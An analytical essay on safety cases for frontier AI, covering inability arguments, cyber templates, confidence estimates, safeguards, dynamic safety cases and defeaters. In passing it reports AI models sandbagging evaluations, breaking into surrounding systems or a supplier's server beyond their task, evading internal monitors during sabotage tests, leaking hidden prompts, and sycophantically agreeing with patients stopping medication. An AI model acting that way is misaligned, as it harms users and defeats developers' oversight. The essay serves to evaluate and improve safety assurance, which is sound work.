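Inability arguments also work only for harms that are hard to cause. The assistant that agreed with heart patients about their tablets needed no dangerous skill. Even a weak model can tell people what they want to hear, so no capability test would have ruled out those deaths.

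### The cyber template

The most detailed inability template concerns cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents it in CAE notation, for a developer who wants to show that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The template begins with total risk. A full safety case would cover several domains, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claim C1.X states that this breakdown is adequate, meaning that the developer has identified all the major domains and that the separate risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support C1.X with outside assessments, and possibly with STPA or FMEA, but the template does not include that work.

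Cyber risk then divides into conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an actor, a way of doing harm (the "harm vector") and a target. In one example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest risk models. AISI, the UK institute that helped write the template, explains in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of harder ones.

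Nobody can safely test an attack on a real power station, so the developer uses proxy tasks instead. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer must show that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. Ideally, experiments with people would establish what score corresponds to each level.

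The last step is the evaluation, in which the model may attempt the tasks alone, with some human supervision, or as an assistant to a person. The developer must then argue that a low score reflects low ability, rather than too little effort by the testers or deliberate underperformance by the model, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on examples of the task provides some evidence against both explanations, although a government with a private collection of vulnerabilities might train the model better than the testers can.

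At almost every level, the template includes a claim that the breakdown is adequate or leaves nothing out. Some of these claims need evidence. The claim that conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks is true by definition, but Goemans and colleagues assume that they have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and that they have identified the main reasons why tests might underestimate a model. The template is still more open about completeness than the ALARP pattern, in which nothing supports the word "all". Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

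Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template instead calls for evidence that the developer will watch for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This branch of the template is an early form of the dynamic safety case, which developers update as they learn. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur before anyone responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. If a developer has released a model for download, it can't take the downloaded copies offline.

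### Trying the template on three surprises

Suppose a developer completes this template for a coding assistant, and the assistant scores below every threshold.

Suppose a water company uses an old version of a control program. A non-expert could give the assistant the old and new versions, ask what changed, and use the answer to exploit a flaw that the update fixed. This is a new route to a listed hazard. If the assistant were too weak to compare the two versions, the inability argument would have covered this route even if nobody had thought of it. But if comparing versions is easier than the proxy tasks, then C4.x, the claim that the proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate, fails even though the test scores are correct.

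Suppose a clinic asks the assistant to speed up its booking system. Working by itself, the assistant breaks into a supplier's server to get the data faster, and the clinic loses access to its prescriptions. The developer had foreseen disruption from computer intrusions, but every risk model on its list involves a person who wants to do harm, and nobody in this case did. This new hazard falsifies C3.x, the claim that the developer chose the right risk models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template is about AI that helps human attackers, and suggest further research on systems that act by themselves. They might assign the accident to a separate safety case on loss of control, but that would help the developer only if someone had already written one that covers clinics and booking systems.

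A new kind of harm could leave all the cyber claims intact. For example, the assistant might make it easy to write convincing reports of software flaws that do not exist. Volunteers who maintain free software might then receive so many that they stop reading reports from strangers, including genuine warnings. Because nobody has attacked anything, only C1.X at the top would fail, and only if the loss of trust counts as a major risk domain.

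More surprising hazards cause claims to fail higher up in the template, where it offers less to support them. Goemans and colleagues describe the proxy tasks in detail but leave claim C1.X to others.

### Putting a number on confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how confident a reader should be in this template. They used the Assurance 2.0 method to expand a small part of the branch on novel attacks, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three others: that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, that the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection, and that the developer takes the model offline within one more day if the top claim has become false. Four side-claims justify the reasoning, making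 seven components in all.

If the conclusion requires all seven and they are independent, the confidence in it is their product. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three main claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. With the side-claims included, the result was only about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about every component, gave zero. To reach 95%, each component would need a probability p such that:

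p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

By the same arithmetic, a safety case with 70 components would need about 99.93% for each.

These figures partly reflect the method. Every additional claim lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. A developer who states a completeness premise and assigns it 80% confidence would report less overall confidence than one who leaves it out. The components are also not fully independent, since the same team and budget may support both monitoring and shutdown. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to obtain, but that trying to produce them can improve the safety case.

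They also had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the concern that cyber risks could outpace monitoring. The eighth, for the concern that a scheming model could get around the testers' training, was 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so the method is repeatable, but a panel of similar models could make the same mistake each time. Developers could reduce most of these concerns with more work.

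Hazards nobody has listed pose a more basic difficulty. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from any remaining doubt. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks. But someone who doubts the monitoring must then estimate the damage from attacks it would miss, which are the same unforeseeable attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest placing more emphasis on resilience but do not solve this problem.

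The expanded version also exposes a weakness in the original branch. A developer could meet all three deadlines and still act too late to stop an attack that does its damage within a few hours.

Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical aid, a checklist of possible defeaters. One entry is whether the developer has considered threats beyond those that immediately come to mind. In the example answer, the developer includes at least one threat not discussed in the literature. A fixed checklist can therefore prompt developers to look for unlisted hazards, although it cannot identify them. Barrett and colleagues also recommend reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They cite an external review of a missile defence system, in which reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

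### Sketches for future models

In 2024, some writers were preparing for inability arguments to stop working. AISI thought capability tests were enough to rule out severe risks from existing models, such as irreversible loss of human control, and planned to sketch safety cases for more advanced models. It expected these sketches to involve a lot of guesswork and did not expect them to give high confidence.

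Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches that year for models at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a level for which the company had yet to work out a convincing safety case. Grosse considered how a developer might argue that a model with sophisticated strategic abilities is safe, based on its inner workings, control measures, or an analysis of its incentives. No such model existed yet. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a post introducing the work to other researchers, stresses that the sketches were not an official plan and quotes the admission that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds" against the risk of sabotage.

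Applying such ideas to a real model was difficult. After Anthropic spent six months on a risk report about misalignment in Claude Opus 4, Bowman (2025) reported in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the usual division into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models.

### What has replaced inability

Clymer and colleagues gave capability tests their top rating for how strong the evidence could be but their lowest for scalability. They reasoned that an AI system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. For cyberattacks and the less demanding biological thresholds, developers can no longer rely on the argument that their models are incapable of causing harm.

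The change from inability arguments to arguments about safeguards began with weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards are good enough for a model that might help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of its powerful capabilities. Fable 5, which is for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's capabilities "to cause serious damage", which is the opposite of what an inability argument would claim.

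OpenAI gave up its inability argument for the most serious cyber risks two months later. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. An inability argument can fail before anyone proves that the model is dangerous, because the developer has to show that the capability is absent.

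OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release on 3 September, reports that Astra found flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI had also retired its capture-the-flag test because newer models scored too highly for it to be informative. Goemans and colleagues had built their template around tests of this type less than two years earlier.

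*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) bases its argument for releasing Astra on safeguards against two pathways to severe cyber harm, which are malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. To reduce the risk of misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added systems that monitor conversations, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. On a set of adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. To reduce the risk of unauthorised actions, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment and adds monitoring that can stop its work. In one test, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its task, and Astra never did.

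In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this combines control with trustworthiness and needs the assumptions of both. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) had predicted that control arguments would eventually fail as well, because they too require the system's capabilities to stay below some limit. Developers would then have to rely on trustworthiness alone.

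Safeguards also make the hazard list more important. A model that can't do a dangerous task is safe in that respect even if nobody has thought of the task, but a filter stops only what its designers built it to recognise. Anthropic described its 2025 filters as blocking "a narrow class of harmful information". For Astra, OpenAI worked from three scenarios of cyber catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on a widely deployed system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. It also considered users who combine harmless-looking steps across several accounts or sessions, much as Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown pattern covers interactions. General training to stay within authorised limits might prevent some harms that nobody listed. But on the whole, an argument that relies on safeguards instead of inability again needs most of the completeness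 premise.

### Where inability arguments survive

Developers still argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities at higher capability thresholds. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. OpenAI made a similar distinction for Astra. OpenAI's evidence on novel threats came from four biology tests, including one in which the model predicts how well versions of a virus shell will form. Astra scored 0.528 on that test, below the threshold of 0.600, and was further below the threshold on the other three. OpenAI set these test thresholds partly by surveying outside experts, and expects to change them.

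Training a model to refuse makes such tests harder to interpret, because a refusal can look like inability. On one set of questions about the practical steps in making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. On a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra scored 0% and its less capable predecessor scored 7.6%. Taken at face value, those scores would make the inability argument stronger for Astra than for its predecessor.

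A pattern library can spread confusion on this point, because an engineer who copies a flawed example repeats its error. Lee and colleagues include a reusable "intrinsic argument", and in their example they claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", partly because training makes it refuse. But someone who can modify a model may be able to train the refusals away, so this evidence belongs under trustworthiness.

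A safeguard can also rely on a model's inability. CyberScoop reported in June 2026 that Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity and biology could come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a test of writing software exploits, Opus 4.8 averaged 5 out of 16, compared with nearly 10 for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Using the older model limits the damage from an unforeseen question, as long as a filter recognises that the question is about cybersecurity or biology.

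In 2026, Barrett and colleagues saw strong reasons to remove the inability branch from a safety case they had taken from Google DeepMind. Many of the defeaters they found would have invalidated an argument based on inability alone but mattered less once the case relied on control. Developers who still use the 2024 cyber template for the most capable models would be arguing for a claim that their own tests contradict.

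### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues think this line of work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They criticise it for narrowing hazards to catastrophes, concentrating on the decision to release a model, and doing too little systematic hazard analysis.

Buhl and colleagues explain that they focused on catastrophes because AI companies' own safety policies do, and they accept that safety cases could cover other risks. Clymer and colleagues likewise mention that a safety case could address harmful bias. This narrow focus is fair as long as the top claim is equally narrow.

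The criticism about timing has become stronger since 2024. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models to aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Clymer and colleagues had focused on deployment, adding only that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. Goemans and colleagues also note that assurance before deployment matters, and expect later safety cases to inform decisions to start or continue training. In 2026, OpenAI treated unauthorised actions as a risk during development as well as after release. It paused some training for two weeks, and restarted one large run only after meeting new safety and security requirements. A safety case that began with the release decision would have started too late to cover the risk during development.

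Feakins and colleagues also give an example of systematic analysis. The developer starts from the fact that it cannot completely remove information relevant to weapons from the training data. It trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another training method to reduce the remaining risk. Finally, whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept that training on human feedback may make the model more sycophantic. A capability test does not include this last step of looking for new hazards created by the developer's own safety measures. Such a step might have led the developer of our assistant to consider the heart patients.

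A likely defence of the template is that an inability argument needs to cover only the easiest routes to harm, so a full hazard analysis would have added little for the models of 2024. The template does suggest STPA and FMEA for the top of the argument, and AISI states that a full safety case would also cover safety culture, staff training and similar matters. This defence was reasonable while models were far below the thresholds, but it does not work for an argument from safeguards, because people designing safeguards need to know what to guard against.

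A smaller complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that, in the branch on novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues placed evidence directly under the claim with no argument in between. Goemans and colleagues could answer that their text explains the connection and that anyone can add the missing claims, as Barrett and colleagues did in 2025. But adding those claims exposed the seven-day delay, so Feakins and colleagues seem right that the omission mattered.

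### The model and its uses

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the safety of the model itself ("upstream"), including its capabilities and the controls its developer adds, from safety in a particular use ("downstream"). This distinction can help show what the templates leave out. For example, the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, and in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff.

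Frontier developers set thresholds for capabilities, which come before hazards in the chain of events leading to harm. McDermid and colleagues point out that in traditional safety engineering, these thresholds "are not hazards or failure modes". The ability to act autonomously, for example, could contribute to many different harms, or to something harmless such as producing pictures of cats. They argue that nobody can assess the risk or the benefit without knowing the application.

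This is a little too strong for inability arguments. If a model cannot help anyone attack a power station, it still cannot when a school or a bank uses it, and the developer can establish this without knowing its customers. But the heart patients, the shelving plan that put bleach beside acid and the clinic's booking system all involved downstream hazards. The developer would have had to study each use to find them, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. McDermid and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an electric car motor. Engineers tried to analyse it without a particular car in mind, and covering every way of fitting it was more complex than analysing an actual design.

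Traditional engineering also offers ideas for testing safeguards. McDermid and colleagues ask whether developers could check their guardrails for common mode failures, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time, as Ariane 5's main and backup systems did. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its filters, so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

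Safeguards, unlike inability, depend on how people access the model. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions can pause Astra's work in OpenAI's own applications. The monitoring cannot link some requests from other companies' software into one conversation, so for those it can only send an alert. A business that builds on Astra therefore has to check which of OpenAI's safeguards still apply to its product before relying on them in its own safety case.

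## Patterns written for hazards found later

A developer that relies on safeguards needs a way to deal with hazards it discovers later. Several groups have proposed keeping the safety argument's structure fixed while the hazard list grows. Lee and colleagues designed one of the patterns in their library on the assumption that it is infeasible to list all of an AI system's hazards before it operates.

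### A library of patterns for AI

The library came from a review of 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI. Lee and colleagues found that many of these claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was or how much worse would be too much. Many also failed to state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release, and the rest had no set way to add a hazard discovered in use to the argument.

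They also argue that bespoke safety cases do not scale for AI because models change too quickly, the evidence comes in too many forms, and teams with no experience of safety cases often have to write them. The review did not test this by comparing how long bespoke and pattern-based arguments take to write or how many hazards each covers.

Speed is the strongest reason to use patterns. If a company releases a model every two months, its engineers cannot spend six months on a new argument for each one. But a pattern speeds up only part of the work. In the British hospitals, teams discovered hazards mainly while mapping care and questioning staff, and a pattern would not have shortened that. Inexperience is a less convincing reason, because newcomers may need a ready-made structure but are also least likely to notice when it does not fit.

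Lee and colleagues hope that language models will draft safety cases for people to check. That could weaken their argument about scale, since a model might write a custom argument as easily as it fills in a pattern. Patterns would then save time mainly for reviewers, who can check a familiar structure faster.

### The discovery-driven pattern

The pattern's top claim is that a system is safe for certain tasks in context C under control K. The developer supports this claim by enforcing limits on the system, explaining and fixing each hazard found, bounding the risk statistically, and following a documented process for finding more hazards.

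The limits might isolate the system, restrict its access to data or cap how often people can use it. A system without a network connection cannot send data to an outsider, whatever instructions it receives. Isolation would also have stopped the assistant in the clinic example from breaking into a supplier's server, even though nobody had listed that hazard. But isolation does not change what an assistant tells its users, so it would not have protected the heart patients.

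When testers or users find a hazard, the developer must work out its cause and show that a repair removes it. Lee and colleagues give prompt leakage as one example, in which a model reveals its hidden instructions and the developer adds a filter. They illustrate the reasoning with a simpler case, in which an AI system kept crashing after long use. Engineers suspected memory leaks, corrupted data or overheating. Tests pointed to memory leaks, and the crashes stopped after the engineers changed the memory management.

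Causes inside a language model are harder to separate. Suppose a developer retrains its assistant until it no longer agrees with test users who want to stop taking their heart tablets. The developer may have removed a general tendency to agree, or may only have taught the assistant to be careful about heart tablets. The test results would be the same either way, but only removing the general tendency would help someone who wants to stop taking epilepsy medicine. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reasoning relies on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias.

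After the repair, the developer runs another evaluation to show that the risk rate r is no higher than a threshold t:

r ≤ t.

The pattern does not define what r counts. Because the evaluation follows the repair of a particular hazard, r most naturally measures how often that hazard still occurs. A developer could repair five hazards and bound how often each still occurs without learning anything about a sixth. To bound the risk from undiscovered hazards, the developer would need something like the capture-recapture or Good-Turing estimates, and would have to accept their assumptions.

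Finally, the developer documents its continuing search for hazards and links the results to monitoring. Lee and colleagues want this evidence to be recent and reproducible, and to show that the evaluations cover everything they should. But they give no method for establishing complete coverage of a system with open-ended uses, so the completeness premise remains, now as a requirement on the evidence.

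The pattern also has no rule for when a developer has searched enough. Such a rule might allow the developer to release the model only after testers have spent 500 hours without finding a new serious hazard.

There is also no rule for stopping a release. Suppose testers find a serious hazard every week for ten weeks, and the developer repairs each one. Many hazards probably remain, because the discoveries aren't slowing down, but the safety case would contain ten successful repairs, which could look like steady improvement.

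### The tender trial

Lee and colleagues report one trial of their library, on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Two people normally score each supplier's bid independently and then settle any differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them. Bids have no definitively correct scores, so the researchers used their "marginal-risk" pattern, in which the developer argues that a new process is no worse than the existing one. The trial didn't test the discovery-driven pattern.

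The researchers prepared 200 synthetic tenders. Two human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of evaluations on average, and a human and the AI in 2.8%. The difference is:

Δ = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points.

To show that the new process was no worse, the researchers required Δ, the difference between the two rates, to be no higher than 5%. But when they reported this test, they entered the rate for the AI and the human, 2.8%, instead of the difference.

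The system passes on either reading of the threshold, but passing does not establish that it is no worse than a second human. Two humans are inconsistent in 3.0% of evaluations. A human and the AI could be inconsistent in 8% and still pass if the threshold applies to the difference between the two rates, or in 4.9% if it applies to the human-AI rate itself.

The sample of 200 tenders is also small. If each tender counted once, there would have been about six inconsistent evaluations, and the 95% upper bound on the rate would be nearly 6%, above the threshold. The reviewers may have made several judgements per tender, since 2.8% of 200 isn't a whole number, and more judgements could lower the bound. But the paper does not say how many they made.

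Consistency is also a poor guide to unexpected hazards. Lee and colleagues define risk in this case as having nine dimensions, including security and fairness, but they quantify only inconsistency. A supplier could hide an instruction in a bid telling the AI to give that bid full marks. Synthetic bids prepared from the government's old scoring rules would probably not contain such an instruction, so the 2.8% figure would not measure how the AI responds to one.

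### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers can also handle later discoveries by connecting the argument to data from the system in use. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) contrast this with the traditional approach, in which engineers establish enough confidence to approve a system and then rarely change the argument. Under the traditional approach, having to change the argument once the system is operating means the original was invalid, so engineers have a reason to avoid updates, which are routine in a dynamic safety case.

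*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the idea with an aviation example. One aim, according to *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, is to check during operation whether design assumptions still hold. Airlines could have checked Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions this way.

Cârlan and colleagues adapted dynamic safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, the system links claims to "safety performance indicators" and partly automates revising the safety case. Cârlan's team demonstrated it on the cyber inability template.

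*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes these indicators, which come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A lagging indicator, such as the number of accidents, measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the number of objects the car's software classified with low confidence, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

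Herd and Heinemann also propose a way to update confidence in a claim. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For example, a traffic cone detection model found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%. The researchers added uncertainty by hand because they could not be sure how good the test data were. Once the system is in use, confidence rises gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately when the indicator crosses it.

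This works well for hazards that have an indicator, but it can mislead about others. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 of its assistant's conversations each week for wrong doses of medicine and finds very few. The uncertainty about the dose claim falls from about 0.02% after one week to 0.007% after three. During those weeks, heart patients are stopping their tablets because the assistant agrees with them, and no indicator measures that. Updates to lower claims feed into the confidence in the top claim, so a manager could see overall confidence rise while patients are dying.

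Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defeater Cards* that continuous assurance frameworks in general need triggers specified in advance. But a trigger can be broad. A developer could include the premise that the hazard list is complete as a claim in the argument, and track the number of serious incidents that match nothing on the list. A single such incident would show that the list is incomplete. Somebody would still have to investigate incidents and recognise the assistant's part in them.

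Lee and colleagues warn that live data could overwhelm the people who assess it, and that updating an argument automatically is computationally complex. They also find no common standards or sufficiently robust tools for this work.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated doubt that would undermine part of a safety case if it were correct. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant gives no dangerous medical advice and cites 5,000 test conversations without a failure.

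| Type | What it attacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The claim | The assistant told a user to stop taking heart tablets |
| Undermining | The evidence | The people who graded the conversations checked only doses |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | None of the test users had a long-term illness |

In eliminative argumentation, engineers build confidence in a claim by listing reasons it might be false and answering each with evidence or further claims. Others can then challenge those answers in the same way. The resulting argument shows which objections the engineers considered, which a diagram of only supporting claims does not.

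The argument's structure can therefore grow. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers are expected to add claims and evidence as they deal with defeaters, so even a case that starts from a template becomes partly custom.

*Assurance 2.0* compares the search for defeaters to the search for hazards. Engineers can overlook doubts just as they overlook hazards. But the proposal also recommends a useful test, which is to ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. It offers a measure of this, where c is the claim, e is the evidence and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true:

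[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A value near zero means the evidence hardly distinguishes a true claim from a false one. This measure can help with the stopping rule that the discovery-driven pattern lacks. Let c be the claim that no serious hazard is missing from the list, and let e be a search that finds nothing new. If the list is complete, the search is certain to find nothing new. If a hazard is missing, a quick search might still find nothing new 90% of the time, which gives (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.05. A thorough search that would miss the hazard only 20% of the time gives about 0.67.

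The developer would have to estimate those percentages. It could train some faults into a copy of the model and see how many the testers find. But the planted faults would be ones somebody had thought of, so the result might be weak evidence about stranger hazards. *Assurance 2.0* generally favours rough judgements such as "low" and "high" over numbers.

It also suggests that a separate team write a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe, similar to the risk cases Clymer and colleagues proposed. The countercase needs only one strong objection to succeed, so the team has a good reason to look for hazards the developer overlooked.

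Recording doubts well can matter almost as much as finding them. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers and found that engineers often document these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently, and that some published ones are too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a short form that records what the doubt attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it.

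In one example, a drone combines readings from radar, a camera and other aircraft's radio signals to avoid collisions. The safety argument assumed that using several sensors would make detection more reliable. Simulated trials and then real flights showed that badly calibrated sensors could make the errors worse. In two of eight test flights, the drone was late to take evasive action. Flying the drone gave engineers a reason to doubt the assumption that they might never have found by only rereading the argument.

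Forms like this could also spread what one developer learns to others. Gohar and colleagues have published 12 more examples from seven systems for others to reuse. If a company discovered that its assistant agreed with patients who wanted to stop their medicine, a shared form could prompt every other developer to check for the same problem. Engineers writing bespoke arguments could also consult such a collection, but a pattern could make this a required step.

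The form does not prevent "defeater hacking", Gohar and colleagues' term for recording many minor doubts and leaving out serious ones to make a case look robust.

### Doubts written by language models

Writing defeaters by hand is slow, so Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, asked GPT-3.5 to write them for two safety arguments. The first, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, had 61 claims and 103 known defeaters. The second, about whether a drone's battery would last for its mission, had six claims and 20 known defeaters.

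The researchers told the model to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. Two of the researchers then compared its answers with the known defeaters. In each argument, the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 known defeaters.

When the researchers kept asking for more doubts about the battery, the model also produced five reasonable ones that their own list lacked. One was that a drone might use extra power dodging repeated interference, such as bird attacks, which do happen.

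The model was weakest at questioning the assumptions behind a claim. For example, one claim about the accelerator involved monitoring a 10-megahertz signal. Human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not. A hazard list can also contain hidden assumptions, such as that every cyberattack has a human attacker.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models would probably do better. Some of its suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about the budget, but Gohar and Lutz don't say how many. If an engineer has to read 200 weak doubts to find five good ones, the method saves less time than the match rate implies. The known defeaters came from people, so a high match rate mainly shows that a model can raise the doubts experts raise. The five additions are better evidence about novel hazards, but they come from one small argument.

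### The BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues try to combine the frontier AI templates with older safety engineering. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument's four modules cover the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models.

Novel hazardous behaviour can appear in more than one of these. In the module for general-purpose models, the developer argues for each capability either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These arguments adapt the categories of Clymer and colleagues, so they help only once somebody has recognised the capability and decided which outcomes are unacceptable.

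The system module accommodates unlisted hazards better. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, within and outside its defined operating context. Engineers identify hazardous scenarios and derive safety requirements from them. A black square on the diagram marks a separate argument about confidence in the list of scenarios, in which the engineers explain how they generated, reviewed and updated it. They must therefore support the premise that the list is complete, which the ALARP pattern does not require.

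That support is easier to provide for a system with a narrow job. In one example, a satellite detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The engineers list two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. They require the system to identify 95% of active fires in its images and to raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. A general-purpose assistant can do far more than send an alert, and because users can ask it for anything, even defining what falls outside its operating context is hard.

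In another example, a hazard led researchers to change a model they had trained to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden changes in the dose can harm patients, and the model would have made such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers gave the model information about changes in dose and penalised large ones during training. This reduced the figure to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. They could make this improvement only because they already knew that sudden dose changes were dangerous.

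The ethics module covers harms that the other three could miss. Its central claim is that everyone affected shares the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on their autonomy fairly. In the job references example, this claim could fail because honest applicants would lose a way of standing out, even though nobody was injured. But to catch this, the developer would have to count job applicants among the people the assistant affects. Habli and colleagues note that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

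They also say that safety arguments for frontier models have yet to face independent scrutiny, and call for case studies of real AI systems.

### A hazard discovered in week three

To compare the proposals, suppose a general-purpose assistant manages its users' calendars. Some users with diabetes rely on it for reminders to inject insulin. When they ask it to tidy up a busy week, it sometimes mistakes one of two reminders labelled "insulin" for a duplicate and deletes it. Every week, 20 people miss injections and end up in hospital. The developer had listed wrong medical advice as a hazard, but not deleted reminders.

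Three weeks after release, a nurse notices that several patients use the same assistant and writes to the developer. The developer takes half a week to disable the deletion of reminders. The number of people who end up in hospital is:

20 × (weeks to notice + weeks to act) = 20 × (3 + 0.5) = 70.

Here is how each proposal might change this. All the figures are invented.

| Proposal | What could reveal the hazard | Claim that fails | Who must act | People in hospital |
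| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery-driven pattern | Continued testing, or the nurse | The assistant is safe in context C under control K | The developer, with no deadline | 70, or about 18 if users must approve deletions |
| Dynamic safety case | An indicator that counts deletions users reverse | The assistant makes only changes that users want | Whoever revises the safety case | 30 if the indicator reacts after a week, otherwise 70 |
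| Defeaters | A reviewer who questions the hazard list before release | The hazard list is complete | Whoever has to answer the doubt | None if the developer acts on the doubt, otherwise 70 |
| BIG argument | A study of how people with diabetes use the assistant | The list of hazardous scenarios is adequate | Whoever is responsible for the whole system | None if the study precedes release, otherwise 70 |

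The figure of 18 assumes that three-quarters of users would notice the mistake when the assistant asked for approval, which would leave five people in hospital each week. It also assumes that the nurse would still notice the problem after three weeks, although rarer problems usually take longer to spot.

The indicator in the dynamic safety case works only because it counts all the deletions that users reverse, not just those involving insulin. Users would also reverse deletions of birthdays and meetings, so the count could rise before anybody connected the deletions with diabetes. An indicator for wrong medical advice would have stayed within its threshold throughout.

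The nurse's letter might arrive alongside hundreds of other reports. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers rank doubts by how much they threaten the safety case, how likely they are to be correct and how much work they would take to resolve. That is sensible, but a doubt based on one letter about a few patients could seem unlikely to be correct, so the developer might leave it until later. A developer could avoid this by prioritizing any report of serious injury, however weak the evidence seems at first.

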